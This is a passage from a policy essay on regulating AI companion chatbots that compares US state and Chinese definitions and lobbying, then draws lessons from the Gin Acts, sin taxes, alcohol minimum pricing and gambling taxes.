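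New York began with a narrower definition and later wrote a much wider one. The 2025 law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law joins these three criteria with "and", so an app that never asked unprompted questions about emotions could argue that it wasn't covered, however intimate its conversations were. The law also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general assistant could plausibly argue that its product is exempt.

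The 2026 law closes both gaps. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a text or voice interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The law exempts three groups of bots, which are those for customer service, those for efficiency, research or technical help, and those for a business's internal use. A company can no longer get an exemption through its marketing, because it must offer the bot solely for the exempt purpose, and a bot in either of the first two groups must also be unable to respond on other topics.

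China's final measures cover services that simulate a person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude services without such interaction. The examples given, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, are customer service, factual questions and answers, work assistants, education and scientific research. The firm thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

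The draft had been more ambiguous. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, pointed out that nearly all public chatbots simulate human traits and can respond emotionally when prompted. They doubted that officials wanted to burden the whole industry, and suggested that the rules might apply to a type of behaviour in any product. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, had proposed a test of this kind. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, it adjusts its replies accordingly, and it answers in a "structured empathetic style".

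Hong's third criterion is close to the warm manner that increased attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Memory made little difference to most outcomes in that trial, but it is part of New York's 2025 definition and, as Eichen and Leong read it, California's. A firm could keep the warm manner, remove the memory and argue that its product was no longer a companion.

### Five test products

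The table applies the definitions to five products. For New York it uses the 2026 law.

| Product | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant used as a friend | Probably covered | Covered, on the wording | Unclear |
| Game character that runs on a language model | Exempt if it can talk only about the game | Covered | Covered if it offers ongoing emotional interaction |
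| Customer-service bot | Exempt | Exempt if it cannot discuss anything else | Excluded |
| Talking toy that runs on a language model | Covered if it can keep up a relationship | Covered | Covered if it offers ongoing emotional interaction |

Companion apps are easy to classify, but general assistants are harder and matter more because so many people use them. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT about her day every evening. California's law probably covers the assistant because it can act as a companion. New York's law seems to cover it because it will talk about anything, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation that settles this. In China, coverage depends on whether officials consider the service as a whole, which is mostly for work and factual questions, or her conversations. Providers there must also file a safety assessment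 when they add human-like interaction to an existing service, so an assistant with a new companion mode would presumably be covered from then on.

California's law could exempt a blacksmith character in a fantasy game if he talks only about swords. The exemption no longer applies if he can also talk with a player about her loneliness. New York has no exemption for games, and its law covers the blacksmith if he runs on a language model but not if he recites a fixed script.

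All three jurisdictions try to exclude customer-service bots, which look harmless. New York's condition is hard to meet, though, because users can often get a bot built on a general language model to discuss other subjects. In 2023, visitors to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got its sales chatbot to write computer code. A bot like that would lose its exemption under a strict reading of New York's law.

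Lawmakers have dealt with talking toys separately. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 867* (2026), approved on September 10, concerns toys with companion chatbots. Before it was signed, Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, described it as a four-year moratorium on making and selling such toys for children under 16. Hughes reports in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (2026) that Governor Hochul has signed a five-year ban in New York.

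New York's toy bill, published by the New York State Senate, uses the narrower 2025 definition of an AI companion. A stuffed bear that remembers a child and asks how she is feeling easily fits that definition. A bear that tells stories and answers questions but never brings up feelings may not. If it doesn't, shops could keep selling it, even though the 2026 chatbot law would cover it as a system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The difference between the two definitions would give the manufacturer a reason to design toys that fall outside the narrower one.

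### Lobbying over exemptions

Much of the lobbying has been about whether the laws cover general assistants. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies had heavy input in drafting many state bills. Some of those bills became law in 2026 with wording that exempts most of the popular chatbots.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed. All except Georgia's contained such an exemption, for chatbots housed within another service. This could exclude the chatbots of Google and Meta, which the companies build into products people already use for other things. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.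 A vice president of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

The exemption resembles the reasoning in the Netherlands, where EA's FIFA packs fell outside gambling law because they were part of a larger game. Being part of something larger doesn't make either product safer. A teenager who confides in a chatbot inside a messaging app is having the same conversation as one who downloads a separate chatbot app, and may find it easier to start.

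The lawsuits also give little support to exempting general assistants. NPR counted at least 75 suits over alleged harm from chatbots. Those who died include a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, a 16-year-old who confided in ChatGPT and a 36-year-old who had developed a relationship with Google's Gemini. Courts have not established that the chatbots caused these deaths, and Google says that Gemini had referred the man to a crisis hotline. But of these three products, a law limited to dedicated companion apps would have covered only Character.AI. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that distinguishing AI companions from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and the design features.

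Some of the industry's complaints about broad definitions are reasonable. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, opposed an earlier version of the 2026 law, objecting that its definition would cover homework tutors, language-learning apps, coding assistants and shopping assistants. According to the memo, that version would also have stopped chatbots from using "I" and "my" with minors, so a shopping assistant could not have said "I found three options for you." The final text has no rule on pronouns, but it keeps the broad definition and has no general exemption for education.

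California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accepted a similar objection in 2025. That September the legislature passed SB 243 and a stricter bill, AB 1064, after what Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, calls a lobbying blitz. Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, saying its restrictions were so broad that they amounted to an unintended ban on minors using these tools.

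### Purpose, capability or use

A legislature can define an AI companion by what its maker intends, by what the system can do or by what people do with it. A definition based on intent gives firms the most certainty, since a company knows what it set out to build. It also gives the company much control over whether the law applies, because the main evidence of intent is design documents and advertising. New York tried this kind of definition in 2025 and moved away from it within 18 months.

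A capability test is much harder to escape, and it covers nearly all language models. The ability that lets a model explain algebra patiently also lets it console someone after a divorce. Legislators who choose this test therefore have to draft the attached duties carefully. New York's 2026 law regulates a list of features, so a spelling tutor with none of them would have little to change. But the list includes flattery and personal opinions, and the Business Council's example of a tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer" could arguably count as either.

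A definition based on use is closest to the harm, but the same product can be a companion for one customer and a spreadsheet helper for another. To tell these uses apart, the firm has to analyse private conversations, though it can do so in aggregate, without anyone reading them. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers used software to classify ChatGPT messages and found that 1.9 percent were about relationships and personal reflection.

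A small share like that would be misleading as a legal test. The Dutch judges gave weight to what most players did with their packs, but a product is compulsive because of how it affects a minority. According to the Pew Research Center, roughly 8 percent of American adults who use chatbots use them for companionship. At that rate, a general assistant with 50 million American users would have 4 million who used it as a companion. A test based on what most users do would exempt that assistant but cover an app with 10,000 users who all used it for companionship. Legislators who want to define companions by use would do better to count the people who use a product that way than to measure their share of its users.

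## Licensing sellers: gin in eighteenth-century England

Once a law defines a product, a government can require a licence to sell it. Parliament tried to license gin-sellers in five Acts between 1729 and 1751, with fees from £1 to £50 a year, so the gin trade allows an unusually direct comparison of cheap and expensive licences. The table gives the main terms, mostly from Sidney and Beatrice Webb's *Liquor Licensing in England* (1903). The terms of the 1751 Act come from Andrew Hanham's account in Wigan Local History's *The Gin Acts, 1729-51*. A pound was 20 shillings, and a shilling was 12 pence.

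| Act | Annual licence | Duty | Who could sell to drinkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1729 | £20 | An extra 5 shillings a gallon on gin and other flavoured spirits | Anyone with a licence, but not on the street |
| 1736 | £50 | 20 shillings on every gallon sold at retail, for all spirits | Publicans with a licence |
| 1743 | £1 | No retail duty, and a slightly higher duty on manufacture | Keepers of alehouses and similar houses, under the supervision of magistrates |
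| 1747 | £5 for distillers | No new duty on spirits | Distillers as well as publicans |
| 1751 | £2 | A moderate increase | Publicans with premises above a minimum value, and no distillers |

### The 1729 Act and Parliamentary Brandy

The 1729 Act covered only flavoured spirits. It named juniper berries, fruit and spices, according to Difford's Guide's *History of gin*, so distillers sold plain spirit, which Londoners called Parliamentary Brandy. Hanham also blames the Act's failure on its wide exemptions and the lack of any effective way to stop unlicensed selling.

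Output probably dipped and then recovered. The Webbs give a figure of 4.6 million gallons for 1727, and Hanham gives 3.8 million for 1730, though the Webbs write that the Act brought no reduction. Parliament repealed the Act in 1733 under pressure from landowners, who sold grain to the distilleries. By 1735 distillers were making 6.4 million gallons.

An Act of 1733 dropped the retail licence and concentrated on street-sellers, many of them women, who faced a £10 fine. Half of the fine went to whoever reported the offence, but people who sold gin by the glass rarely had £10. A seller who couldn't pay could spend up to three months in a house of correction (a prison for minor offenders), and the informer then got nothing. According to London Lives, an online history of the city's poor, the authorities prosecuted very few street-sellers.

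### The £50 licence of 1736

Parliament went much further in 1736, with a bill it hurried through in a few weeks, according to Peter Clark's *The ‘Mother Gin’ Controversy in the Early Eighteenth Century* (1988). The Act covered all spirits, which closed the loophole for plain ones, and applied to any sale under two gallons. Difford's Guide equates the £50 licence with 14 months' wages for a skilled craftsman. The duty alone came to 7½ pence on a quarter of a pint, when gin-shops were reportedly offering to get customers drunk for a penny.

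Sellers took out two or three of these licences in seven years. Some distillers in Cambridge tried to stay within the law by moving into the wine trade and opening taverns, but the university objected that only it could license public houses in the town. Most gin-sellers carried on illegally. In 1743 Lord Bathurst told the House of Lords that coffee-houses, alehouses, shops and private houses were all selling gin in secret. The Bishop of Salisbury, who wanted a stricter law, admitted that the open scenes in the gin-shops had gone, but thought people were drinking as much as ever out of sight.

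The excise records are consistent with what he said. Distillers' output fell for three years after the Act and then rose faster than before, to 7.2 million gallons in 1742. The Webbs give two figures for 1734, 4.9 million and 6.1 million gallons, so output rose by either 45 or 18 percent over those eight years. Hanham's figure of 6.4 million for 1735 suggests that the smaller increase is more accurate. Throughout, the government collected duty from distillers on gin that almost nobody could legally sell by the glass.

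The price of the licence also left the government with few sellers who would help enforce the law. Sellers who have paid for a licence have a reason to report rivals who haven't, because those rivals undercut them. But there were only two or three licensed sellers, so the government had to pay other people to report unlicensed ones.

### Paid informers

Under English law at the time, private citizens could bring offenders to court and keep part of the fine. Drawing on earlier research by Jessica Warner and Frank Ivis, Ziegler (2025) argues in *A “Complete Anachronism”?* that informing becomes a business only when there are many offenders and the rewards are large and certain. Rewards were uncertain under the 1733 Act because street-sellers could not pay the fines. The 1736 Act also made innkeepers and publicans liable, and they usually could pay. Between the autumn of 1736 and the summer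 of 1738, informers reported about 12,000 offences in London, or roughly 18 a day.

Some informers blackmailed sellers, lied in court, or disguised themselves and talked people into selling them gin. Warner (2000), in *A predatory social structure*, traced 198 informers in Westminster and found that most worked alone, when an opportunity came up, although people at the time complained of criminal gangs.

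Londoners hated the informers. In January 1738 attackers beat and kicked one and crammed dirt into her mouth, and a newspaper reported that she had died of her wounds. That month a crowd of about 1,000 also besieged the house of Thomas De Veil, a magistrate who enforced the Act vigorously, until soldiers drove them off. Juries acquitted some of the accused sellers, and magistrates became reluctant to take evidence from informers.

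Parliament answered with harsher laws. From 1737, anyone who went to the house of correction instead of paying the fine faced a whipping "until his or her body be bloody". A 1738 Act made it a felony to attack an informer, required the Excise to pay the informer's reward when the offender could not, and fined constables £20 if they refused to help. According to Ziegler, the violence increased greatly after these Acts. Hanham describes a burst of prosecutions in 1738, then several years in which magistrates did little to enforce the law.

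Local officials had been unreliable from the start. Early in 1736, before the £50 licence existed, a committee of magistrates in Middlesex, the county around London, found that nearly half of the constables it employed sold spirits themselves. It also counted 4,939 licensed dram-shops and 2,105 open ones with no licence of any kind. The unlicensed sellers had set up a common fund to pay for their defence in court.

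### Cheap licences from 1743

By 1743 Britain was at war and the government needed money. It introduced a bill, drafted by a large distiller named Kent, that cut the licence fee from £50 to £1 and abolished the 20-shilling retail duty. Lord Bathurst argued that since the government could not stop the sale of gin, it should let people sell it openly and charge enough duty that the poor could not afford to drink heavily. The bishops opposed any law that would legalise the trade.

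Lord Hervey, another opponent, pointed out that duties and licence fees would give the government a reason to want more gin sold. He expected magistrates to refuse licences to gin-shops for a year or two, and then to receive private instructions to license anyone who asked. There was some basis for this. The Bishop of Salisbury complained that magistrates never refused a licence to anyone who could pay, and the Webbs found no record of magistrates withdrawing a licence for misconduct.

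The disaster Hervey predicted did not happen. Distillers paid duty on 7.0 million gallons in 1751, slightly less than in 1742, so the long rise in output had stopped. The new licence may not have been the cause, but legalising gin-shops evidently did not set off another surge.

Meanwhile, Parliament kept changing who could sell gin. Soon after the 1743 Act, it limited licences to keepers of houses of public refreshment, excluding distillers, grocers and the small general shopkeepers known as chandlers. In 1747 it let distillers sell to drinkers again without a magistrate's approval, for reasons the Webbs could not find. The novelist and magistrate Henry Fielding condemned the abuses that followed, and the 1751 Act took away the distillers' right again.

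The cheap licence had not ended illegal selling. Hanham cites a 1749 report of more than 17,000 gin shops in London and over 4,000 convictions for selling without a licence. The number of shops may well be too high, since reformers were campaigning for a new law, but even a third as many would have been a lot to supervise.

The government prepared the 1751 Act more carefully than the earlier ones, consulting the main groups in the trade, and the bill met little opposition in the Commons. The licence fee rose to £2. Unwin (2016), in *‘Ladies Delight’*, gives it as 20 shillings, probably because a newspaper of the time quoted the increase instead of the total. The condition on premises mattered more than the fee. In London a licensed house had to rent for at least £12 a year or have a rateable value of £10, which ruled out cellars, garrets and wheelbarrows. Unwin counts 1,879 licences in London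 and the surrounding area in 1751.

Further laws, most of them passed by 1753, restricted how magistrates granted licences. They could do so only at a special annual session, and no brewer or distiller could take part in the decision. A publican needed two other people to guarantee his good behaviour. Outside London and the larger towns, new applicants also needed a certificate of good character from the clergyman and churchwardens or from several substantial householders. Parliament also made it harder for sellers to sue magistrates or to have a case thrown out over a flaw in the paperwork, as their lawyers had often done.

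### Whether the Acts reduced drinking

Output fell steeply after 1751. The Webbs give 7.0 million gallons for that year, 4.5 million for 1752 and 1.8 million for 1758. Hanham's figures for consumption are higher but fall at a similar rate, from 8.5 million gallons in 1751 to 5.9 million in 1752 and 2.1 million by 1760. The usual explanation, given in History Today's *End of the Gin Craze*, is that Parliament finally succeeded by combining a higher duty with strict licensing.

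Warner, Her and colleagues (2001) disagree in *Can legislation prevent debauchery?*. They studied spirits consumption in England from 1700 through 1771 using time-series analysis, which relates changes in one quantity to changes in others over time. Their variables included taxes and real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living), and they also used historical sources. They found that each of the three major Gin Acts, even the 1751 Act, reduced consumption for a short time before it rose again. They concluded that the 1751 Act had succeeded "by accident rather than by design". This fits what they knew of enforcement, because the state had few resources to keep up local pressure on sellers after the first months.

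A rise after 1751 may be compatible with the fall in output, because the figures above skip from 1752 to 1758 or 1760 and output could have recovered in between. In 1757, after crop failures, Parliament banned distilling from grain, and the ban lasted until 1760. The lowest figures therefore come from years when making gin from English corn was illegal or had only just become legal again. The best evidence that the 1751 Act worked is the drop in output in its first year, which was 36 percent by the Webbs' figures and 31 percent by Hanham's. Part of that drop may have had other causes, since Unwin notes that consumption was already falling before the Act.

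Wages and harvests probably explain much of the rest. Good harvests in the 1730s raised real wages, so working people could afford more gin, as London Lives points out. Bad harvests reversed this in the 1750s. Food prices rose and wages fell, according to Sky History's *18th century gin craze*, so the poor had less to spend on gin. Higher grain prices also made landowners less dependent on sales to distillers, which could have weakened the interest that had helped to repeal the 1729 Act. Hanham, who thinks the 1751 Act had an immediate effect, also credits the growth of brewing and cheaper beer.

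Tastes may have changed as well. iMinds' *The Gin Craze* (2016) lists Methodism and propaganda against gin among the possible causes of the decline in drinking. Warner and colleagues compare the gin years with modern drug scares, in which use rises, peaks and then falls. In their view, consumption fell only after many people had experienced gin's effects. If so, it would eventually have fallen under almost any law.

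No statistical method can completely separate these causes with 72 years of data and three major Acts. The timing of the laws makes this harder, because Parliament acted when alarm about gin was greatest. That tended to be when consumption was high, and unusually high figures often fall back with or without a new law. There is a good case that licensing brought a large part of the trade under the law, but it is doubtful that it made people drink much less for long.

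### When a licence works

The £50 licence failed partly because it was not worth holding. Suppose that a licence costs *F*, that an unlicensed seller has to pay a fine of *P* on average *q* times a year, and that trading openly is worth an extra *B* a year. A seller who cares only about money will take the licence if

*F* < *qP* + *B*.

If the fine is £10 and trading openly brings no benefit, a £50 licence pays only for a seller who expects more than five fines a year. A £1 licence pays for anyone who expects more than one fine in ten years. This calculation leaves out the duty, which made legal trade even less attractive in 1736. The benefit of trading openly, *B*, also varied between sellers. A publican with a sign over the door and regular customers gained much from it, but a woman with a basket and a bottle gained little, so even a cheap licence would have been a poor deal for her.

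The conditions of a licence can also be enforced only if losing it would harm the seller. The later Acts improved on the earlier ones by giving licences to people with a building and a reputation to protect, and by making two other people answer for the seller's conduct. However, the threat of losing a licence meant little if magistrates never withdrew one. After 1753 they could refuse or renew licences as they saw fit, but by the Webbs' account they still cared more about getting sellers licensed than about limiting the trade.

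Officials would have had to make about six visits each working day to inspect 1,879 licensed houses once a year, and nearly 60 to inspect 17,000 gin shops. The premises rule therefore made enforcement easier by reducing the number of people who could legally sell gin.

These conditions come from one trade in one country, and when Parliament came closest to meeting them, harvests were also bad and beer was cheaper. They explain why the 1736 Act failed more convincingly than they prove what a good licence can do.

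### Who would hold a licence for AI companions

AI companions aren't sold in shops, but a government could require a licence from any of the three kinds of company that supply them. One develops the language model, another makes the app (often with someone else's model), and a third runs the app store.

The app maker is the closest match to the publican. It writes the personas, decides whether the app sends notifications, sets the prices and holds the records of how long people use it, all of which an inspector could examine. There also seem to be few enough app makers to inspect. The Economist's estimate of hundreds of companion apps is well below the number of licensed gin-sellers in and around London in 1751. Counting general assistants would add a few very large companies. An app maker that wants subscribers also has much to gain from trading openly, because it needs a payment company,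 advertising and a place in the app stores.

Model developers are fewer still, but a licence for them would have to cover far more than companions. A developer sells the same model to a companion app and to a company that summarises contracts, much as a distiller might have sold alcohol to both a publican and an apothecary. The 1751 Act dealt with this by making distillers sell only to licensed retailers, according to Sky History. A companion law could likewise let developers supply a companion app only if its maker held a licence. This would work where the model runs on the developer's computers, since the developer can cut off a customer who loses the licence.

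Licensing developers would not work for open-weight models, because revoking a developer's licence does not affect copies other people already have. Releasing such a model is more like giving away a still than selling a bottle of gin. A government could forbid developers to publish any model that might serve as a companion, but that would include nearly every capable language model, and models already published would stay in circulation. Open-weight models would weaken a licence for app makers less, because anyone who builds an app on one still has to find customers and collect their money.

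China already uses app stores, the narrowest point of control, to regulate AI companions. Under its 2026 measures, a company must file a safety assessment with the provincial internet regulator before it launches a companion service. Latham & Watkins explain that an app store must check the status of the assessment and filing before it lists the app. If the store finds a violation, it must act, for example by refusing to list the app, issuing a warning, suspending services or removing the app. The regulator reviews the reports in writing every year and can inspect a company on site if it has failed to do an assessment.

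The measures, as the law firm describes them, require a filing that app stores check, not a permit. For an app maker, this works much like a licence, because an app without the filing should not appear in the store. Removal is also likely to hurt a company more than the fines. These run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) when a company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan when the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. A company with Character.AI's peak revenue of $5.3 million a month would take in $15,000 in about two hours. However, the authorities can also order such a company to stop providing the service, which it could not treat as a routine expense.

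App stores could have a conflict of interest, as the Middlesex constables did. They usually take a share of what users spend inside apps, so a store that removes a popular companion gives up income. Google has a further conflict because it runs an app store and also makes Gemini, an assistant that some people use as a companion. In 1753 Parliament kept brewers and distillers out of licensing decisions. The equivalent for companion apps would be for a public authority to decide which apps qualify and for stores only to check its list. Funding that authority with a fee for each user would raise Hervey's objection again, since its budget would grow with the industry. A flat fee would avoid this, though it would burden small makers most.

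### Where users would go, and what they would lose

Users can still get round a store check by using a web browser or by running an open-weight model at home, with no seller involved. Most people probably wouldn't bother if the licensed apps remained attractive.

How many users would leave depends largely on what the licence requires. Few people would give up an app because its maker had to keep records or admit inspectors. But if the conditions removed the warmth that people come for, the most attached users, whom the law most needs to reach, would have the strongest reason to look elsewhere. An unlicensed app might have no procedure for a user who talks about suicide, and nobody would be tracking how many hours people spent on it. The 1736 Act similarly moved drinkers from open gin-shops to back rooms, where magistrates were less likely to see them.

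Withdrawing a companion app's licence would also be harder on its users than withdrawing a publican's licence was on his customers, who could drink the same gin down the road. Someone whose companion app shuts down may lose years of conversations and a character they are attached to, even if they can copy its description into another chatbot. A regulator may therefore hesitate to withdraw the licence of an app with a million users, and the company will expect that hesitation.

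China's measures include a penalty that partly avoids the problem. Latham & Watkins report that the authorities can order a provider to correct a violation within a set period and suspend new registrations. The company stops growing, which its investors will notice, while existing users keep their companions. This would put less pressure on a company that already has most of the users it expects to get, and it wouldn't protect existing users if the product is harming them. But a regulator could use it early, before a violation was serious enough to justify closing the service.

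## Taxing the product

A tax raises the price of a product and leaves buyers to decide whether it is still worth buying. Parliament both taxed and licensed gin, but often changed the duty and the licence in the same Act, so the gin years provide little evidence about the effect of price alone. Economists have much better evidence on modern alcohol, tobacco and sugary drinks.

### How high the tax should be

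The traditional reason for taxing a harmful product is that its users impose costs on other people. Since about 2000, economists have added a second reason, the self-harm cost, which is the harm buyers do to themselves but fail to count when deciding to buy. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023), in *Sin Taxes*, stress that only the uncounted harm matters. If someone understands the risks of drinking and decides the pleasure is worth them, this second reason doesn't justify taxing them, however large the risks.

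Suppose that adding £1 to the price makes buyer *i* give up *r* units, and that each unit does uncounted harm *h* to the buyer and harm *e* to others. If society gives everyone's money equal weight, the best tax per unit is

*t* = Σ *r*(*h* + *e*) / Σ *r*,

which is the average harm per unit, weighted by how much each buyer responds to the price. Each purchase that the tax prevents avoids harm of *h* + *e*, but it also loses something that the buyer valued at *t* more than it cost to make. A higher tax is worthwhile as long as the avoided harm is larger, on average, than that loss.

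The weighting can greatly change the best tax. In a group of ten buyers, suppose nine do themselves no uncounted harm and the tenth does himself £2 of it per unit. If a £1 price rise makes each of the nine buy one unit fewer and the tenth buy three fewer, the best tax is (3 × £2)/12, or 50p. If the tenth buyer doesn't respond to the price, the best tax is zero, because any tax would take his money without helping him and would deter the others from some harmless purchases.

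Even so, a small tax can do a lot of good and little harm. *Optimal taxes for sin goods* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2005) shows why, using potato chips as an example. Suppose a bag costs $1 and does $2 of damage to the eater's future health, so it is worth buying only for someone who values it at more than $3. A shopper who gives both the price and the damage 90 percent of their proper weight will buy any bag she values at more than $2.70. A 10-cent tax raises that threshold to $2.79. Each bag she no longer buys would have made her 21 to 30 cents worse off. The tax also deters some people with perfect self-control, but only from bags they value at between $3.00 and $3.10, so they lose at most 10 cents a bag.

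With these costs and simple assumptions about tastes, the best tax is 14.9 percent of the price if half the population has this self-control problem and 5.6 percent if a fifth does. The lower figure is probably the better guide because a compulsive product harms a minority, although that minority's self-control problem may be much worse than a 10 percent error.

### Whether poor users gain or lose

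Poor people spend a larger share of their income on many of these products than rich people do. In the United States, the poorest quarter of the population spent 3.2 percent of its income on cigarettes, while the richest quarter spent 0.4 percent (Gruber and Kőszegi, 2004, *Tax incidence when individuals are time-inconsistent*). This looks like a strong argument against taxing these products.

Gruber and Kőszegi reply that a smoker who wants to quit may be better off with a higher price. Using American spending data from 1980 to 1998, they estimated that a 1 percent price increase reduced the number of cigarettes bought by about 1.1 percent among the poorest quarter and 0.4 percent among the richest. The poorest smokers therefore cut down enough that their total spending on cigarettes did not rise. They also stood to gain a great deal in health. Counting only the years of life lost, the researchers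 put the cost of a pack to the smoker at $35.64, roughly 100 times the usual estimates of its cost to other people.

Whether a cigarette tax helps or hurts poor smokers depends on how much they underweight the future. If self-control problems are ignored, a tax of $1 a pack costs the poorest quarter 1.69 percent of income. With a mild self-control problem, in which smokers give later months 90 percent of their proper weight, the net loss shrinks to 0.56 percent. With a severe one, at 60 percent, the loss becomes a gain worth 3.6 percent of income. Laboratory experiments give values across this whole range, and Gruber and Kőszegi admit that there is little evidence on smokers. Even if poor smokers gained on average, some would not cut down at all and would just end up poorer.

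A response published by the Cato Institute objects that, even if the numbers are right, the state should not enforce the preferences of a person's future self over what that person chooses today. This objection seems most persuasive when applied to people who are content with what they do. It is less persuasive when applied to smokers, since eight in ten Americans who smoked said they wanted to quit. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56 percent expected to have stopped within five years, but only 31 percent had.

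### How drinkers respond to price

Burton, Sharpe and colleagues collected 50 systematic reviews for *The relationship between the price and demand of alcohol, tobacco, unhealthy food* (2024) and found that higher prices consistently went with lower demand. They also looked for reviews on gambling but found none.

*Meta-analysis of alcohol price and income elasticities* puts the average price elasticity of alcohol at −0.50 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. This means a 10 percent price rise cuts drinking by about 5 percent. Tax is only part of the price, so it has to rise by more than 10 percent to raise the price by that much. Doubling an alcohol tax reduced consumption by 10.8 percent on average within a year, according to *Reducing alcohol use through alcohol control policies in the general population*.

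Heavy drinkers respond less to price in percentage terms. Pryce, Hollingsworth and Walker (2018), in *Alcohol quantity and quality price elasticities*, used 13 years of British household spending diaries and found an elasticity of −0.71 at the lower quartile of drinking, −0.23 at the 90th percentile and −0.18 at the 95th. But heavy drinkers buy so much more alcohol that a price rise can still cut their purchases by a larger amount. The heaviest-drinking fifth of households bought 47 units per adult each week (a British unit is 10 ml of pure alcohol), and the second-lightest fifth bought just under 6. Applied to those averages, the elasticities imply that a 10 percent price rise would cut heavy drinkers' purchases by about 1.1 units a week and light drinkers' by about 0.4.

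There is also direct evidence that heavy drinkers buy less alcohol after a large tax rise. In 2009 Illinois raised its tax on beer by 21 percent and on wine and spirits by 90 percent. *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies* reports that heavy-drinking households there then cut their alcohol purchases by 6.4 percent relative to those in other states.

Heavy drinkers can partly offset a price increase by buying cheaper drinks. Pryce and colleagues found that when the general price level rose by 10 percent, the price paid per unit rose by 6.9 percent for drinkers at the lower quartile of consumption but only 2.8 percent for those at the 95th percentile.

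### Scotland's minimum price

A price floor makes this kind of switching much harder. Since May 1, 2018, shops and pubs in Scotland have had to charge at least a minimum price for alcohol, at first 50p a unit. A shop can absorb a tax by cutting its margin, but it can't sell below the floor. The floor also mainly affects the cheap, strong drinks that heavy drinkers favour. The disadvantage for the government is that sellers keep the extra money.

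*Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations* (Wyper, Mackay and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland with England, which had no minimum price, up to the end of 2020. It estimated that Scotland's minimum price cut deaths wholly caused by alcohol by 13.4 percent, or 156 a year (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 18.4 percent). The improvement was clearest among the most deprived 40 percent of the population. Hospital admissions fell by an estimated 4.1 percent, though this could be due to chance.

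Earlier studies had found that alcohol sales fell by only about 3 percent, so a 13 percent fall in deaths is surprisingly large. That figure could be right if the heaviest drinkers cut down most, but a study of people in treatment for alcohol problems found no sign of this. Buykx, Perkins and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy on people*, interviewed 706 patients in Scotland and northern England. The share of Scottish patients who paid an average of less than 50p a unit fell from 61 percent to 6 percent within months, but their drinking did not change significantly compared with the English patients' drinking. The researchers had planned a sample big enough to detect a 20 percent fall in drinking, so they could have missed a smaller one. They also found no evidence that patients had turned to other drugs or fallen deeper into poverty.

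Holmes, Morris and colleagues, in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* (2026), think some very heavy drinkers must have cut down, because deaths from liver disease and alcohol dependence fell so quickly. Pandemic drinking complicates the later figures. Alcohol-specific deaths in Scotland rose 13 percent between 2019 and 2025, from 1,020 to 1,152, according to National Records of Scotland's *Alcohol-specific deaths fall 3%* (2026). In England they rose 29 percent over the same period, to 7,776, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Alcohol-specific deaths rise in England in 2025* (2026). This comparison is crude, but it is consistent with the price floor having done some good.

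Inflation reduces the real value of a fixed minimum price. By the end of 2024, it took 63p to match the value of 50p in 2018. The Scottish government had raised the floor to 65p that September. Holmes and colleagues' model predicts that a 65p floor would cut drinking by 12 percent compared with a 50p one, but it assumes that both rise with inflation. The actual increase did little more than restore the floor's original value.

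### Taxes on gambling and the governments that rely on them

Gambling has no posted price, so it is harder to tax in a way that players notice. Most gambling taxes take a share of what the operator wins. Britain, for example, charges 20 percent on the takings of most slot machines after prizes. If a player lost $60 an hour on a machine, such a tax would take $12 of it, and the player would see no difference.

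A tax like this may not reduce play at all. An extra game costs the machine's owner almost nothing, so the owner sets the machine to win as much as possible over time. The most profitable setting stays the same when the government takes a fifth of the money. The owner might remove a few machines that no longer cover their rent, but the tax mainly reduces the owner's profit and gives players no reason to stop.

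Tax revenue from gambling gives governments a reason to keep people playing, a problem Lord Hervey had warned about with gin. Australia's Productivity Commission reported in 2010 that gambling supplied about a tenth of the states' tax revenue. It estimated that problem gamblers account for around 40 percent of spending on gaming machines, which means they also supply around 40 percent of what a flat tax on the machines brings in. A state that cured them all would lose much of that revenue. When Britain cut the maximum stake on betting-shop machines in 2019, the Treasury raised the tax on online casino games from 15 to 21 percent to replace the lost revenue. The rate rose to 40 percent in April 2026.

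State lotteries show the same conflict more plainly, because the state is the seller. American states keep about 30 percent of lottery proceeds, which works as a tax built into the ticket price. Allcott and colleagues found that poor numeracy and other signs of bias explain 43 percent of purchases. In their model, the big multistate games do more good than harm, though they may hurt heavy spenders.

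Reliance on the revenue doesn't mean the tax is too high. *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* (Haavio and Kotakorpi, 2007) modelled how voters with self-control problems would set a sin tax, and in most cases they chose one lower than would be best for society.

### Levies that pay for treatment

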